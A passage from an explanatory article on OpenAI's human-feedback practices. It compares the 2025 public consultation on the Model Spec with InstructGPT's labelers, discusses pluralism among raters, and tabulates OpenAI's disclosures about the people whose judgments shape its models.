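The 80% figure is encouraging for OpenAI, but it doesn't mean that 80% of people endorse the Model Spec. The document leaves much open to the ranker's interpretation. OpenAI gives the example of a line saying that the model should generally fulfill requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum", which could support several different rankings. The ranker had also been trained on human preference data before it applied the rules, so some of its agreement with the participants could come from earlier raters' preferences. A different ranker using the same text might produce a different score.

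### What the public dataset contains

OpenAI released the participants' judgments, which it hadn't done with those of the InstructGPT labelers. One of the prompts asks whether people should stop eating beef. Of the fourteen people who ranked the answers, seven preferred a balanced one that listed environmental, health, ethical and cultural considerations, and five preferred one that stressed personal freedom. One person favored an answer about culinary traditions, and another ranked the balanced and personal freedom answers equal. Nobody gave first place to the answer that told everyone to stop, and nine called it unacceptable.

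InstructGPT's training data would usually have contained only one of these rankings. The full set of fourteen shows disagreement at the top and consensus at the bottom.

Participants also ranked the answers twice, once by their own preference and once by what would be best for the world. One participant personally preferred the answer about traditions but ranked it worst for the world and the balanced answer best. InstructGPT's labelers produced a single ranking, so a reward model trained on their data couldn't separate the two standards.

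The consultation gathered fewer judgments than the forty labelers had. A thousand people reviewing 5 to 20 prompts each produce 5,000 to 20,000 rankings, while OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on rankings for 33,207 prompts. The consultation involved about 25 times as many people, but each person had less influence on the result than a full-time labeler.

### How OpenAI turned the responses into changes

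OpenAI tried two ways of turning rankings into rules. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Model Spec, and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the second, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model then checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed, such as that participants would want the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. But reading every response becomes impractical as the number of participants grows.

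OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. Some clarified loose wording in the Model Spec where participants wanted what it already intended. Others would have changed a principle. OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others, and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. Reviewers considered risks that a participant looking at a single answer would have little reason to think about, such as a permissive rule helping someone manipulate people on a mass scale.

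This is a sensible reason not to copy every majority preference into the rules. It also means that OpenAI made the decisions and the participants provided what Coyne would call evidence without authority. OpenAI lists among the study's limitations that it didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It also acknowledges that a process with so many automated parts may not seem legitimate enough.

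### Written rules or more varied labelers

Hiring more varied labelers affects a model more directly than consulting the public on rules does, because labelers' preferences go into the reward model without anyone having to put them into words. A preference from a public consultation has to be written into the Model Spec, pass the review, and then influence training through the people or systems that apply it.

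People can read the rule and object to it. If they think the model should help with a persuasive essay for an unpopular cause, they can point to the relevant line and ask OpenAI to change it. They can't do this with a preference spread over thousands of rankings. But much of what labelers influence would never appear in a rule, because it is hard to write down exactly how warm a reply should sound or when a fourth example becomes tedious, though people notice both immediately when they compare two answers.

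González Barman, Lohse and de Regt argue for changing who gives the feedback. They favor pluralism, which here means deliberately including people with different perspectives, for both epistemic and ethical reasons. The epistemic argument draws on social epistemology, the study of how groups come to know things. If everyone on a team shares an assumption, nobody is likely to question it, so people with other experiences can find mistakes the rest would miss. For example, a team of young graduates might all approve an answer telling a pensioner to "just use the app", while an older labeler might see the problem immediately. The ethical argument is that a technology used by very different people should respond to more than one group's needs.

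The epistemic argument is strongest for hiring members of groups that a team has overlooked, since they run into the team's mistakes. But hiring some of them doesn't help much if the developer pools everyone's judgments into one score. If 1,000 labelers split between two answers in the same proportion as a team of forty, the best-fitting gap between the answers' scores would be the same. If OpenAI changed the mix of labelers so that most preferred the other answer, the model would favor that answer, and the former majority would lose out instead.

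Feedback from people with different views is therefore most useful when the developer also makes use of their disagreements. It could train separate models, give more weight to the people an answer affects, or have the model present both views where people disagree. OpenAI similarly wrote in 2025 that no single default will satisfy everyone and that it might eventually define several.

A larger and more varied team is also harder to supervise closely. With a thousand contractors, the company has to rely more on written guidelines, so it matters a great deal who writes them. This is a good argument for both consulting the public, which can improve the guidelines, and hiring varied labelers, who can show where the guidelines produce answers that some people find wrong.

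### What developers disclose

The 2023 review of feedback research found that few developers describe their labelers in any detail. That review covered research papers, whose authors have some incentive to explain their methods. ChatGPT had far more users than most of the models in those papers, but its launch post gave no such details about its labelers.

OpenAI's own disclosures have changed in kind:

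| | InstructGPT paper, 2022 | ChatGPT launch post, 2022 | Post on reviewers, 2023 | Public consultation, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose judgments | Labelers | AI trainers | Reviewers | Members of the public |
| Number of people | About 40 | Not given | Not given | About 1,000 |
| How OpenAI chose them | Screening test | Not given | Not given | English readers in 19 countries |
| Demographics | 19 survey responses | None | Promised | Aggregated statistics |
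| Instructions or rules | Excerpts | None | Portion on political and controversial topics | Full Model Spec |
| Individual judgments | A few samples | None | None | Public dataset |

The last column is the most complete, but its 2025 statistics describe people whom OpenAI consulted about its rules. They don't replace the demographic information promised in 2023, which was about the people who rated ChatGPT's answers for training. Readers still can't find out how many people rated answers for the current ChatGPT or which countries they live in.

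Journalists have filled some of the gaps. They used payslips and internal documents to report the pay at Sama, and they obtained documents with details of Project Stagecraft. But such reports usually cover one vendor or a few workers, so they can't show the make-up of the whole workforce.

In 2022 the Partnership on AI, a San Francisco nonprofit, published voluntary guidelines on fair pay and other practices for people who do this kind of work. When NBC published its report a year later, Google's DeepMind was the only technology company that had publicly committed to them.

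Privacy was an obstacle to fuller disclosure about a team of forty, but it is a weaker one for a workforce of more than a thousand. A company with a workforce that size could combine small groups to protect privacy and still publish how many people rated its answers, where they lived, and what share of the ratings came from each region.
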